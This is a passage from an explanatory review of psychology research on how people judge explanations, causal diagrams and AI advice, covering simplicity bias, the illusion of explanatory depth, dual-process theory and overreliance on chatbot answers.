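| 20% of clocks | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% |
| 80% of clocks | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% |

When the faults are common, a clock with only one of them is unusual, so the two-fault explanation is four times as likely as the single-fault one. Someone who ignored the absent faults would compare 80% with 64% (80% of 80%) and still prefer the single fault.

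Participants rated which explanation was more likely on a scale from -5 to 5, where positive numbers favoured the single fault. The average was 1.84 when the faults were rare. It should have been equally far below zero when they were common, but it fell only to 1.13. Of the 96 participants whose answers the researchers could classify, about 43% always favoured the single fault, as people would if they ignored the absences, and 14% correctly switched when the faults were common.

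The answers that participants compared included the absent faults, so missing information does not explain the bias towards simpler explanations. In the second study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo changed the story so that the absences mattered. Three machines need 4, 2 and 2 ounces of oil, and exactly 4 ounces have gone from the store-room. Either the first machine used the oil or the other two did, so explaining the amount requires thinking about which machines did not need refilling. The bias became weaker in this study and in the third, which described the absences as causes of other effects.

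Ignoring absences probably explains only part of the bias. In earlier work by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, people still preferred simpler explanations after the researchers statistically controlled for how likely people thought each explanation was beforehand and how well it predicted the evidence.

### When people want more causes

Other experiments have found the opposite preference. Zemla, Sloman and colleagues took explanations from websites, including "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for easy answers to hard questions. According to Improbable Research's *People's preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017), people preferred complex explanations. One question was why China's population was rising despite the one-child policy. People preferred an answer with several causes, such as longer lives, exemptions for rural families and rich people who paid the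 fines, to an answer with only one. They also seemed to assume that the causes in the answer were real. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) likewise found that people want complex explanations for complex events.

These findings can fit with Lombrozo's. On Zorg, Tritchet's syndrome explains both symptoms by itself, so the other two diseases are alternatives to it, and adding them explains nothing more. The causes of China's population growth add up, so each one that an answer includes explains a little more of the growth. The subject may also matter, since Johnson and colleagues found in 2019 that people strongly preferred simple explanations of physical systems but not of social ones.

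How simple an explanation is also depends on which causes one counts. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, distinguish the number of causes in an explanation from the number of root causes, which the explanation leaves unexplained. They found that people prefer explanations with fewer root causes. "The heat dehydrated him, the dehydration lowered his blood pressure, and the low pressure made him fall" has three causes but only one root cause, the heat. People could therefore like this much detail and still prefer simple explanations.

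Korman and Khemlani (2020) found that people judge an explanation more complete when its parts fit together into a single model than when they form several separate ones. If an explanation lists only "the heat dehydrated him" and "low blood pressure made him fall", the reader doesn't know whether the dehydration contributed to the fall.

The hospital's table does badly by both standards. It lists eight factors without explaining any of them by another or showing how any would cause a patient to return. A nurse might therefore find it both too complicated and incomplete, even though it includes everything the model used. A short causal story might satisfy her more, but it might not lead her to a better choice.

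### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also tend to think they understand how something works better than they do, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002 by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, cylinder locks and helicopters. Most people rated themselves fairly high. They lowered their ratings after writing a step-by-step explanation of how the device works, and again after trying to answer a practical question, such as how to pick the lock or how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. After reading an expert's explanation, they thought that their original understanding had been shallow but that their new understanding was much deeper.

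The illusion is much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures, such as baking a cake. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises several reasons for this. People who can name the parts of a device tend to assume they know how the parts work together. It is also harder to tell whether an explanation of a device is finished than whether one has named a capital. A feature attribution might encourage the same mistake, since it lists the parts of a prediction with a number for each.

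Chromik and colleagues tested this with people who played private lenders on a website. The participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, with a model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each request. Red and blue shading showed how far each fact raised or lowered the estimate from a baseline of 32%. Participants could view more requests or make up a borrower and see what the model would predict.

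Forty people took part by video call with a researcher, and 107 took part alone online. After exploring the display, they wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and then saw how they had done. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. The online group also gave a rating before seeing any attributions.

| Rating given after | With a researcher | Alone online |
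|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the attributions | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The attributions made the online participants feel they understood the model better. But they answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average, and the participants with a researcher answered 2.85. Guessing would have produced an average of 1.86. After seeing their results, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any attributions.

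Six of the participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest some reasons for the errors. They realised that the facts about a borrower affected each other's contributions, but often misjudged by how much. Some built a rule from a few striking cases, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and overlooked the effect of another fact. Some also expected effects to go in only one direction, so that each extra dependant would always raise risk or always lower it, and called the model illogical when this did not happen.

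Everyone who took the test had seen the attributions, so the experiment cannot show whether the attributions helped people predict what the model would do. People also predictably rated their understanding lower after learning that they got most of the answers wrong. The drop after writing an explanation is more informative, because nobody had seen any results yet. It was clear only among the people with a researcher present, who spent about 10 minutes exploring the display and 11 minutes writing, compared with about 4 and 7 minutes for the online participants. Chromik and colleagues think the online participants relied on quick, low-effort judgement, and conclude that explaining a model to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people willing to make the effort.

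## Fast and slow thinking about explanations

Dual-process theory describes how quick judgements, like those made by Chromik and colleagues' online participants, relate to careful ones. It suggests two very different reasons why a complete explanation might fail.

### Defaults and overrides

Suppose five machines take five minutes to make five toys. How long would 100 machines take to make 100 toys? Many people immediately think of 100 minutes. To get the right answer, they have to notice that each machine needs five minutes to make one toy, so 100 machines working at the same time would also take five minutes.

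The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised dual-process theory in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In his version, System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, and gives the answer of 100 minutes. System 2 is slow and takes effort, but can work out the correct answer.

Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich explain more exactly how fast and slow thinking are connected. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) summarises Evans's view that people start with a fast default answer and turn to slow thinking only if they detect a conflict or feel uncertain. Slow thinking can then lead them to endorse the default or override it. *Causal Illusions* (Thorstad, 2016) explains that Stanovich also separates deciding to override the default from working out a better answer. People may therefore get the problem wrong because they never doubt the answer of 100 minutes, or because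 they doubt it but can't work out the right one.

Steven Sloman instead thinks that both kinds of thinking run at once and compete, with the fast kind usually finishing first.

Critics have objected to long lists of features like Kahneman's. If people had two systems, the features on each list should go together, so that whatever is fast is also automatic and effortless. Keren and Schul argued in 2009 that they do not. For example, a nurse who has checked thousands of doses may apply a written rule quickly and without effort, although following rules is supposed to be slow thinking. Evans and Stanovich answer that slow thinking has only one defining feature, which is that it uses working memory to hold information in mind while a person works with it. Slow thinking usually takes longer, but that is not part of the definition. This is a good answer, but it makes the theory harder to test,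 because researchers can easily time how long a nurse looks at a table but cannot easily measure how much working memory she uses.

Fast thinking can also be logical. Wim De Neys argued in 2012 that people have quick intuitions about logic, even when they also think of a wrong answer quickly. People who fall for a puzzle like the one about the machines often seem to sense that something is wrong, and are less confident than when they answer a similar puzzle without a trap. So a fast reaction to an explanation isn't necessarily bad. An experienced nurse, for example, may see at a glance that a prediction is odd.

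### Is causal judgement fast or slow?

In 1977, someone plugged in a toaster just as New York lost power, and exclaimed that they had blown out the whole neighbourhood. Thorstad uses the story to introduce his hypothesis that people identify causes in two ways. In a fast process, they rely on what they perceive, especially timing. In a slow one, they consider whether the supposed cause could have produced the effect through any mechanism.

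Thorstad tested this with animations. In one, a hand touched a record and the record began to turn. In another, the record began to turn even though the hand moved without touching it. People given one second to answer judged the second kind of event causal 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people given ten seconds. The extra time made no clear difference when the event was obviously causal or obviously not.

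In another of his experiments, 57 people turned a dial to show what they thought as they watched. The first time they saw an illusion of this kind, they leaned towards "cause" about 1.2 seconds after the effect and towards "not a cause" by 12.7 seconds. The change was not statistically significant when Thorstad included the later illusions, perhaps because people had become suspicious. People also took longer to call an illusion causal than to call a real cause causal, which he considers tentative support for Sloman's view that fast and slow thinking compete. These were small experiments for a master's thesis, on events that people could watch.

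A patient's recovery is different, because nobody can see a medicine working. Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute, in *Thinking fast and biased* (2026), studied how people judge causes from a series of cases. They showed 200 people the records of 40 imaginary patients. Twenty had taken a drug and 16 of them recovered. The other twenty had not taken it, and 16 of them also recovered. The usual measure of the connection between the drug and recovery is

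Δp = P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug) = 16/20 − 16/20 = 0.

The records therefore contained no evidence that the drug worked, but participants rated its effectiveness at 51 out of 100 on average. People who said they trusted their intuitions gave slightly higher ratings (a correlation of 0.18), and people who said they were willing to weigh evidence against their beliefs gave slightly lower ones (-0.18). But people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were not clearly less prone to the illusion (-0.04). Blanco and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may not measure this preference well, or that people may put their effort into analysing irrelevant information.

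In an earlier experiment, 200 other participants chose which of 30 patients to treat. Their ratings were not significantly related to any thinking style. But 87 of them gave the drug to every patient, so they never saw what happened without it and could not have learned from those 30 records that the drug was useless, however carefully they thought.

Causal judgement therefore seems to be both fast and slow. A coincidence can suggest a cause within about a second. People can reject that cause by thinking slowly, but only if they have the right evidence and look at the part of it that matters.

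### Too little thinking or wasted effort

Evans and Stanovich's version of the theory allows for two kinds of failure with the hospital's table. In one, the nurse never starts to think about the table. She sees that the prediction comes with eight numbers, assumes that a system able to produce them must be competent, and accepts the 50%. This is the neglect account, in which people think too little and the explanation makes the advice more persuasive even though they don't read it.

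Or perhaps she does think about the table, but her effort is wasted. She tries to keep eight numbers in mind at once and loses track, or she spends a minute wondering why living further from the hospital should lower a patient's risk. This distracts her, and she forgets that the patient's daughter has moved in, which makes the table's entry for living alone out of date.

The accounts predict different things:

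| | Neglect | Wasted effort |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Hardly any longer with an explanation, whatever its length | Longer, especially when there are many entries |
| Errors when the machine is right | Fewer, because people accept more advice | More, if details talk people out of good advice |
| Errors when the machine is wrong | More, because people accept more advice | No fewer, and perhaps more, because people miss the entry that matters |
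| Effect of slowing people down | Fewer errors, if the explanation contains a clue to the mistake | Little, unless people were overloaded only because they were in a hurry |

Researchers have to count errors separately for right and wrong advice, because overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a decision has two options, the machine is right in a share *p* of cases, and people accept a share *a* of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. Then

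accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

If the machine is right 80% of the time and people accept 70% of its advice, they will be right 62% of the time. Suppose an explanation that nobody reads raises acceptance to 80%. Accuracy rises to 68%, although people are no better at recognising mistakes and now accept 80% of the wrong advice instead of 70%. If the machine were right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy.

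In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, even random highlights helped people judge hotel reviews, which fits the neglect account. Chromik and colleagues' results fit the wasted-effort account better. Participants accompanied by a researcher explored the display for more than twice as long as those who were alone online, but did hardly any better on the questions.

### An experiment with feature attributions

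*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that explanations fail only because people don't process them properly. Other researchers have found that explanations sometimes make decisions worse, and Matschak and colleagues think this is hard to explain by people thinking too little or not at all. A nurse who ignored the table completely should decide as well as she would have without it.

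This is a good argument against the idea that people simply ignore explanations. It is weaker against the neglect account, because an unread explanation can do harm by making the machine look competent.

In their experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. After each judgement, they received a model's advice and could change their answer. For 102 of them, the advice came with a feature attribution, which the researchers kept short to avoid overloading people. The model was 98% accurate in its original tests, but the researchers altered some of the data so that its advice in the experiment was right only half the time. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the model seemed, and how responsible it was for the result.

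Across both groups, people switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one about 1.0 times in twelve, and from a wrong answer to the model's right one 0.6 times in twelve. On average, they would have done slightly better without the advice. When advice is right only half the time, people who start out right more often than wrong have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

The people who found the model transparent were pulled in opposite directions, according to the statistical model that Matschak and colleagues fitted. These are the estimated effects of perceived transparency on how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong one:

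| Path | Effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | -0.26 |
| Through trust in the model's competence | +0.21 |
| Through holding the model responsible | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

Matschak and colleagues interpret this as a conflict. In their view, transparency helps people notice bad advice, but it also makes the model seem competent and people feel less responsible for the outcome, so they check its advice less carefully. Noticing bad advice requires people to think about the explanation, while the other effects need only an impression of it.

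There are reasons to be cautious about this interpretation. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but not trust or feelings of responsibility, which they measured after people had made all twelve decisions. People who had often followed the model may have concluded that they must have trusted it. The researchers also didn't measure fast or slow thinking, and used dual-process theory only to interpret the results.

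The explanations themselves also had little visible effect. The correlation between seeing them and giving up right answers was only 0.105, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people. People who found the model more transparent also corrected more of their own wrong answers, and this benefit (+0.17) was almost exactly as large as the harm that Matschak and colleagues emphasise. This looks more like a general willingness to follow the model, as the neglect account predicts, than like confusion over the details. But the display had only a few features, so it was not a strong test of overload.

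### Following an AI's answers

Two other groups have studied what happens when people can ask an AI for an answer. Their experiments test advice rather than explanations, because they don't compare the same advice with and without an explanation. But they still help us judge how carefully people check an AI's answers.

Shaw and Nave gave people seven reasoning problems like the one about the machines. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone, while 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short rationale. People working alone solved 46% of the problems. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

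Participants consulted the chatbot about half the time. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure probably overstates how often this happened. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind most easily, and people working alone got more than half the problems wrong, so many participants might have given the same answers without it. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence that the chatbot misled people, but it doesn't show that they stopped thinking. Someone could work hard on a problem, get stuck and then follow the chatbot.

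In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. On a problem without the chatbot, 33% of them were right, compared with 47% of those with no limit. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, participants with the time limit followed it 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those without. The limit made people worse at reasoning on their own but no more likely to follow bad advice, so giving people more time may not do much to stop them from following it.

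Money and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20% for the other participants, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers. Because they received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

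In the first experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong. Once they had consulted it, though, they were not clearly less likely to follow it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who enjoyed effortful thinking less were also easier for an AI adviser to persuade. In Blanco and colleagues' experiments, this trait made no clear difference to the causal illusion. Enjoying effortful thinking may help people resist a machine's answer without helping them find the relevant evidence in a set of records.

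Shaw and Nave also propose that AI is now a third system of thought. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that they consider AI as influential in decisions as intuition and deliberation. Their experimental results can be explained without a third system. A human adviser who was right half the time could also raise people's accuracy with good answers and lower it with bad ones, and dual-process theory already allows for people accepting an adviser's answer without checking it.

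### Forgetting to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, always let participants decline to answer, an option that most experiments leave out. In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They deliberately chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

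In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. The researchers then gave participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one, and did neither if they declined. The fourth of the five experiments reminded people of these stakes at every question. Its results are below (the last column is what remains after the other two).

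| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, money | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under these rules, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. People without the AI lost about half a cent per question on average, and people with it lost about 6 cents, even though they could have lost nothing by declining every time.

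With no money at stake, the AI's advice cut the share of right answers from 28% to 11%, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. In an earlier experiment that measured confidence, the advice also raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Letting people choose whether to see the advice made little difference. When the AI's answer appeared automatically and no money was at stake, people declined 1% of the time.

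Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions to make the AI fail, so that following it could not be a sensible way to use a reliable tool. These figures therefore don't measure how often AI systems are wrong in general, and some newer models got most of the questions right. But the participants didn't know that the AI was unreliable. If the chatbots they used at home were usually right, they had some reason to expect the same here. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers to the same extent.

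The experiments also don't show why people answered. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may trust the AI, find it easier to commit to an answer that is already there, or take the answer's fluency as a sign that they know enough. Only the last is clearly a failure of slow thinking.

### When skipping an explanation is rational

Both accounts treat the nurse's behaviour as a failure, but she may have good reasons not to read the table. Reading it takes time she could spend on patients.

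Suppose the hospital's model advises on 100 patients and is wrong on 20, and that the nurse would otherwise accept all its advice. If she reads every table, she catches 5 of the mistakes, but the details also talk her out of 4 good decisions. She gains one correct decision. At a minute per table, that decision costs her 100 minutes, and she could reasonably conclude that it isn't worth it. Now suppose a targeted explanation takes 15 seconds to read and helps her catch the same 5 mistakes without causing any new ones. She would gain five correct decisions for 25 minutes of reading. (All these figures are invented.)

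In general, reading is worthwhile if

(mistakes caught − mistakes caused) × value of a correct decision > cost of reading.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued for a cost-benefit view of this kind in 2023. They think people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and that overreliance on machines is therefore not inevitable. In 2024, Kaur and colleagues applied a related idea, the economist Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, to people who use tools for interpreting machine learning models. Simon's idea is that people with limited time and attention look for an answer that is good enough instead of the best possible one.

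Experiments on advice partly support the cost-benefit view's prediction that people will check more carefully when mistakes have worse consequences. In Marcoccia and colleagues' fourth experiment, people consulted the AI on average for 5.3 of the six questions when nothing was at stake, but for only 4.5 when they could earn or lose money. They also answered more questions correctly when money was at stake. Since a few cents changed what people did, they must have had some unused ability to check.

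However, people can sensibly weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit and still decide badly if they misjudge how often the machine is wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants received no feedback in the first experiment, and their confidence did not clearly fall when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. If they believed it was nearly always right, checking would have seemed pointless. Telling them its true error rate might have changed their behaviour more than giving them a longer rationale for each answer.

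The view also suggests a different reason why slowing people down might work. With a compulsory pause, one form of what designers call cognitive forcing, reading the table delays the nurse less because she has to wait anyway. But the pause would be wasted if the table didn't contain the information she needed. Liao and Varshney point out that what she needs depends on her purpose. Rough rules or similar past cases may be enough for predicting what will happen, and take less effort to understand, while finding the source of a problem may require a chain of causes.

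The nurse also has to decide whether to read each table before she knows what is in it. For most patients, the eight numbers will not change what she does, so she may learn to skip the tables and then miss the one that still lists a patient as living alone after his daughter has moved in.

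## How prior beliefs change the use of causal information

A nurse who reads the hospital's table already has beliefs about why patients come back, whereas people in experiments on invented substances have no prior beliefs about them. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested whether causal information based on expert guidance helps people with ordinary decisions about weight, diabetes and money. The information clearly improved people's answers to one of the four questions and clearly worsened their answers to two.

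### Advice about weight and diabetes

In the first experiment, 1,718 people advised Jane, an imaginary student who wanted to avoid gaining weight in her first year at college while still having fun and making friends. A third saw only the question, another third also read a short text about what affects weight, and the rest saw the question and the same information in a causal diagram. The researchers counted the healthy diet as the correct answer because it was the most direct cause of weight change.

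| Advice | Question only | Causal text | Causal diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain a healthy diet (correct) | 88.8% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
| Walk for 30 minutes every weekend | 9.1% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Avoid hanging out with friends | 0.9% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Watch less television | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

People answered significantly less accurately when they saw the text or the diagram with the question than when they saw the question alone. The small difference between text and diagram could be due to chance. People who said the diagram had helped them did no better than people who said it had not affected their answer.

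The causal information may have given people a reason to choose wrong answers they would otherwise have dismissed. Every wrong answer became more popular except watching less television, which did not exactly match anything in the diagram. A weekend walk fell short of the recommended amount of physical activity, but physical activity was one of the causes shown. Avoiding friends matched an indirect cause.

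In the second experiment, 582 people advised Bob, who had recently learned that he had type 2 diabetes and was about to meet his friends for hamburgers. The correct advice was to order a grilled chicken salad and ask his friends to go for a bike ride, the only option that covered both diet and exercise. Among people who did not have diabetes, a simple causal diagram raised accuracy from 69.9% to 86.6%.

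Among people with type 2 diabetes, 8 of the 13 who saw only the question answered correctly (61.5%), compared with 5 of the 10 who saw the diagram (50.0%). One more correct answer in the diagram group would have almost closed the gap. The difference was not statistically significant, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 50 percentage points to a rise of about 30. Even so, The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that these participants' accuracy "dropped to just 50%", and Zheng and colleagues write in their abstract that people with experience do worse.

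Among people given the diagram, those with diabetes did significantly worse than those without diabetes. This comparison between the groups doesn't show that the diagram harmed either one. The test of whether the diagram affected the two groups differently was inconclusive (p = 0.09).

### Confidence

Zheng and colleagues then repeated both experiments with 887 new people and asked them how confident they were in their answers. For the question about Bob, they analysed only responses from people without diabetes.

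| Question and information | Correct | Very confident |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, question only | 89.1% | 82.6% |
| Weight, causal text | 81.3% | 73.6% |
| Weight, causal diagram | 77.4% | 69.5% |
| Diabetes, question only | 66.9% | 41.7% |
| Diabetes, causal diagram | 86.6% | 68.8% |

The effects on accuracy appeared again, so they are unlikely to be flukes. Like accuracy, confidence fell on the familiar topic and rose on the unfamiliar one.

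Lower confidence seems to explain only part of the drop in accuracy among people who saw the diagram. Accuracy on the weight question fell from 91.5% to 81.8% among people who were still very confident, and from 78.1% to 66.7% among those who were only somewhat confident. If the diagram had made some people less sure without changing accuracy at either level of confidence, overall accuracy would have fallen only to about 87%. The researchers also asked about confidence after people had answered, so some participants may have felt unsure because they had found the question hard, rather than answering badly because they felt unsure.

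### What people know and what they think they know

In the fourth experiment, 586 people first compared their knowledge of diabetes and personal finance with that of other people their age. They then answered two questions about everyday life and three about unfamiliar systems: a conveyor belt with coloured switches, robots that make music when they see certain lights, and aliens that plant thoughts in each other's minds. Everyone was given causal text or a diagram for the unfamiliar systems. They got about 80% of these questions right, so they could understand and use causal information.

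The aliens formed a chain in which each thought had a 90% chance of reaching the next alien. Planting a thought in the alien just before the target therefore worked 90% of the time, while planting it one alien earlier worked 81% of the time (90% of 90%). With the diagram, 23% of people mistakenly chose the earlier alien. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a similar preference for the start of a chain led people to tell Jane to avoid her friends.

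The finance question was about James, who was close to retirement and wanted to reduce the risk to his savings. The correct advice was to sell some of his shares and keep the money in a savings account. Accuracy was 70.3% with the question alone and 58.0% with causal information. This drop did not clearly depend on whether people had made their own retirement plan choices.

A new diabetes question asked how a man called Alan could reduce his risk of getting the disease. For people without diabetes, causal information made no clear difference. Among the 19 people with type 2 diabetes, all 7 who saw only the question answered correctly, compared with 5 of the 12 who also had causal information. This difference was statistically significant, so it is better evidence of harm than the result for Bob. But Zheng and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the difference would not have been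 significant if one of the 7 had answered wrongly.

Participants also took short tests of their actual knowledge. Those who thought they knew more about diabetes scored slightly worse on the diabetes test, and self-rated knowledge of finance was unrelated to the finance score. People with experience of either topic tended to think they knew more about it. They scored slightly higher than other people on the finance test but slightly lower on the diabetes test.

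Zheng and colleagues had expected causal information to do most harm to people who thought they knew a lot. A conference abstract, *The Role of Causal Information and Perceived Knowledge in Decision-Making*, had reported this pattern. On the finance question, however, the largest fall was among people who thought they knew less than others:

| Self-rated finance knowledge | Question only | Causal text | Causal diagram |
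|---|---|---|---|
| Less than others | 80.6% | 58.6% | 51.6% |
| About the same | 68.9% | 58.0% | 55.8% |
| More than others | 66.7% | 58.5% | 62.2% |

These groups did not differ significantly in how far their accuracy fell, so the table doesn't show that modest people lost the most accuracy, but it doesn't support the idea that overconfident people did either. On the diabetes question, the percentages differed in the direction the researchers had expected, though again not significantly.

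Actual knowledge of finance helped people answer the finance question. In *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams*, Korshakova and Kleinberg (2025) report that actual knowledge was also associated with better decisions about managing diabetes, while perceived knowledge was associated with worse ones. Simpler diagrams improved accuracy regardless of what people already knew.

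### Examining one's own knowledge first

If people use causal information badly because they overestimate what they know, showing them the gaps in their knowledge might help. Kleinberg and Marsh (2020) tested this in *Tell me something I don’t know* with five questions about preventing or managing type 2 diabetes.

Some participants first explained step by step how diabetes develops and how people manage it, as in the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth. Their ratings of their own understanding fell from 4.63 to 4.24 on a seven-point scale. Others only listed characteristics of diabetes, and their ratings hardly changed. In a second experiment, some people took a 24-question quiz on diabetes and others took no quiz. These are the accuracy figures for people without diabetes:

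| Before the decisions | Question only | With a causal diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Listed characteristics | 74.8% | 60.1% |
| Explained how diabetes works | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| Took no quiz | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| Took a quiz | 72.7% | 71.8% |

The diagram lowered accuracy by about 14 points when people did neither the explanation task nor the quiz. Doing either one removed this harm, but people with a diagram still did no better than people without one. Explaining how diabetes works had no clear effect on people with the disease. They rated their understanding higher to begin with, and Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that this group's beliefs may be harder to change.

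These results don't fit well with a simple rule that causal information helps with unfamiliar topics and harms with familiar ones. People without diabetes had done much better with Bob's diagram, but here they did much worse with a different one. The material may explain the difference. Bob's diagram was deliberately simple, and the correct answer was the only one that combined diet with exercise. Kleinberg and Marsh's diagrams had six factors each, and participants had to work out which factors mattered. Their later study, *Less is more*, directly compares diagrams of different sizes.

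It is also unclear why the harm disappeared. Kleinberg and Marsh expected people to notice gaps in their knowledge and fill them from the diagram, but people who did this successfully should have done better than those without a diagram. Perhaps participants decided they could manage alone and ignored the diagram. There is some support for this in the second experiment, where people who had not taken the quiz spent significantly longer on the questions when they had a diagram, while people who had taken it did not. In the first experiment, though, people took longer on the questions when they had a diagram, whether or not they had explained how diabetes works.

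The quiz may instead have helped by reminding people of useful facts. If the benefit came from learning how little they knew, telling them their scores should have helped, but it made no difference. However, quiz scores were also unrelated to decision accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that remembering more facts helped.

### How people explained their choices

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people to write down how they reached their decisions. Participants answered the questions about Jane and James and two others about diabetes, one of which Kleinberg and Marsh had already used. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to see causal text, a diagram or no extra information. Accuracy was 61.6% with no extra information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. Text and diagrams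 both lowered accuracy significantly, and the difference between them was not significant.

The researchers then sorted the written answers by the kinds of reasoning people mentioned. People without causal information mentioned their prior knowledge and experience more often, while people with it referred more to the information they were given. Those with a diagram also reasoned more about causes.

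When people had no extra information, those who mentioned prior knowledge, experience, logic or how practical an option was tended to answer correctly. When they had a diagram, only mentioning logic was still associated with correct answers. When they had text, mentioning logic was also associated with correct answers, and mentioning prior knowledge was again a significant predictor. People who mentioned information from the question tended to do worse both with text and with no extra information.

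According to the supplement to *Causal Information Changes How We Reason*, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.3 times as high when people mentioned logic and 1.8 times as high when they mentioned prior knowledge or experience. They were about 0.7 times as high when people mentioned information from the question.

These are correlations, and people don't always know why they chose something. Someone who writes a logical justification may just be better at such questions. But the results suggest that causal information can displace reasoning that already worked. Most people know that diet matters for weight, and they gave Jane the right advice without a diagram. When they had one, they may have focused on the arrows instead of what they already knew. The hospital's table could similarly distract a nurse from the daughter who has moved in, although these experiments used facts about the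 world rather than explanations of predictions.

### Conflict with existing beliefs

Zheng and colleagues favor the explanation that people struggle to combine new information with beliefs they already hold. They also considered whether a familiar topic led experienced people to think fast and ignore the diagrams, but experienced people spent about as long on the questions as inexperienced people did. Ignoring the diagrams would also not explain why accuracy fell.

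A causal diagram can conflict with someone's beliefs even if everything in it is true. Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh found that people trusted a causal model less when it left out causes they expected to see. This loss of trust can happen only on a topic where people already have expectations.

False beliefs are associated with worse judgements. In *How Beliefs Influence Perceptions of Choices*, Kleinberg, Korshakova and Marsh (2023) asked 292 people how strongly they believed various health claims, such as that cannabidiol (CBD) oil reduces blood sugar, and how reasonable they found various actions. Compared with people who did not believe a false claim at all, those who fully believed it rated the corresponding wrong action about 17 points higher on a 100-point scale and the correct action about 10 points lower.

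In a second experiment with 576 people, half also saw small diagrams supporting the correct actions. The diagrams did not change the ratings of either correct or wrong actions. Perhaps people added the new information to their old beliefs without giving any of them up. For example, someone can accept that insulin controls blood sugar and still believe that CBD oil does too. This explains why information might fail to help but not why it would make people do worse.

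The 2025 study of people's reasoning tests the conflict explanation more directly, and the results fit it only partly. When the information was given as text, people who said it partly matched their beliefs did worse, but people who said it didn't match at all did better, even though they had the most to reconcile. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the people who saw no match ignored the text and relied on what they already knew, while those who saw a partial match tried to fit the two accounts together. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the results.

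The weight question is a bigger problem for this explanation. Causal information had repeatedly lowered accuracy on that question, yet 67% of people said the information matched their beliefs, the highest share for any of the four questions. Conflict with prior beliefs can hardly explain the lower accuracy for most of them. Displacement fits better, because a diagram can distract people even when they agree with all of it.

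### What counted as a right answer

All these decisions were hypothetical, with participants advising imaginary people. There were also few questions, so the wording of any one could greatly affect the results. For instance, the evidence about personal finance comes entirely from the question about James and his shares.

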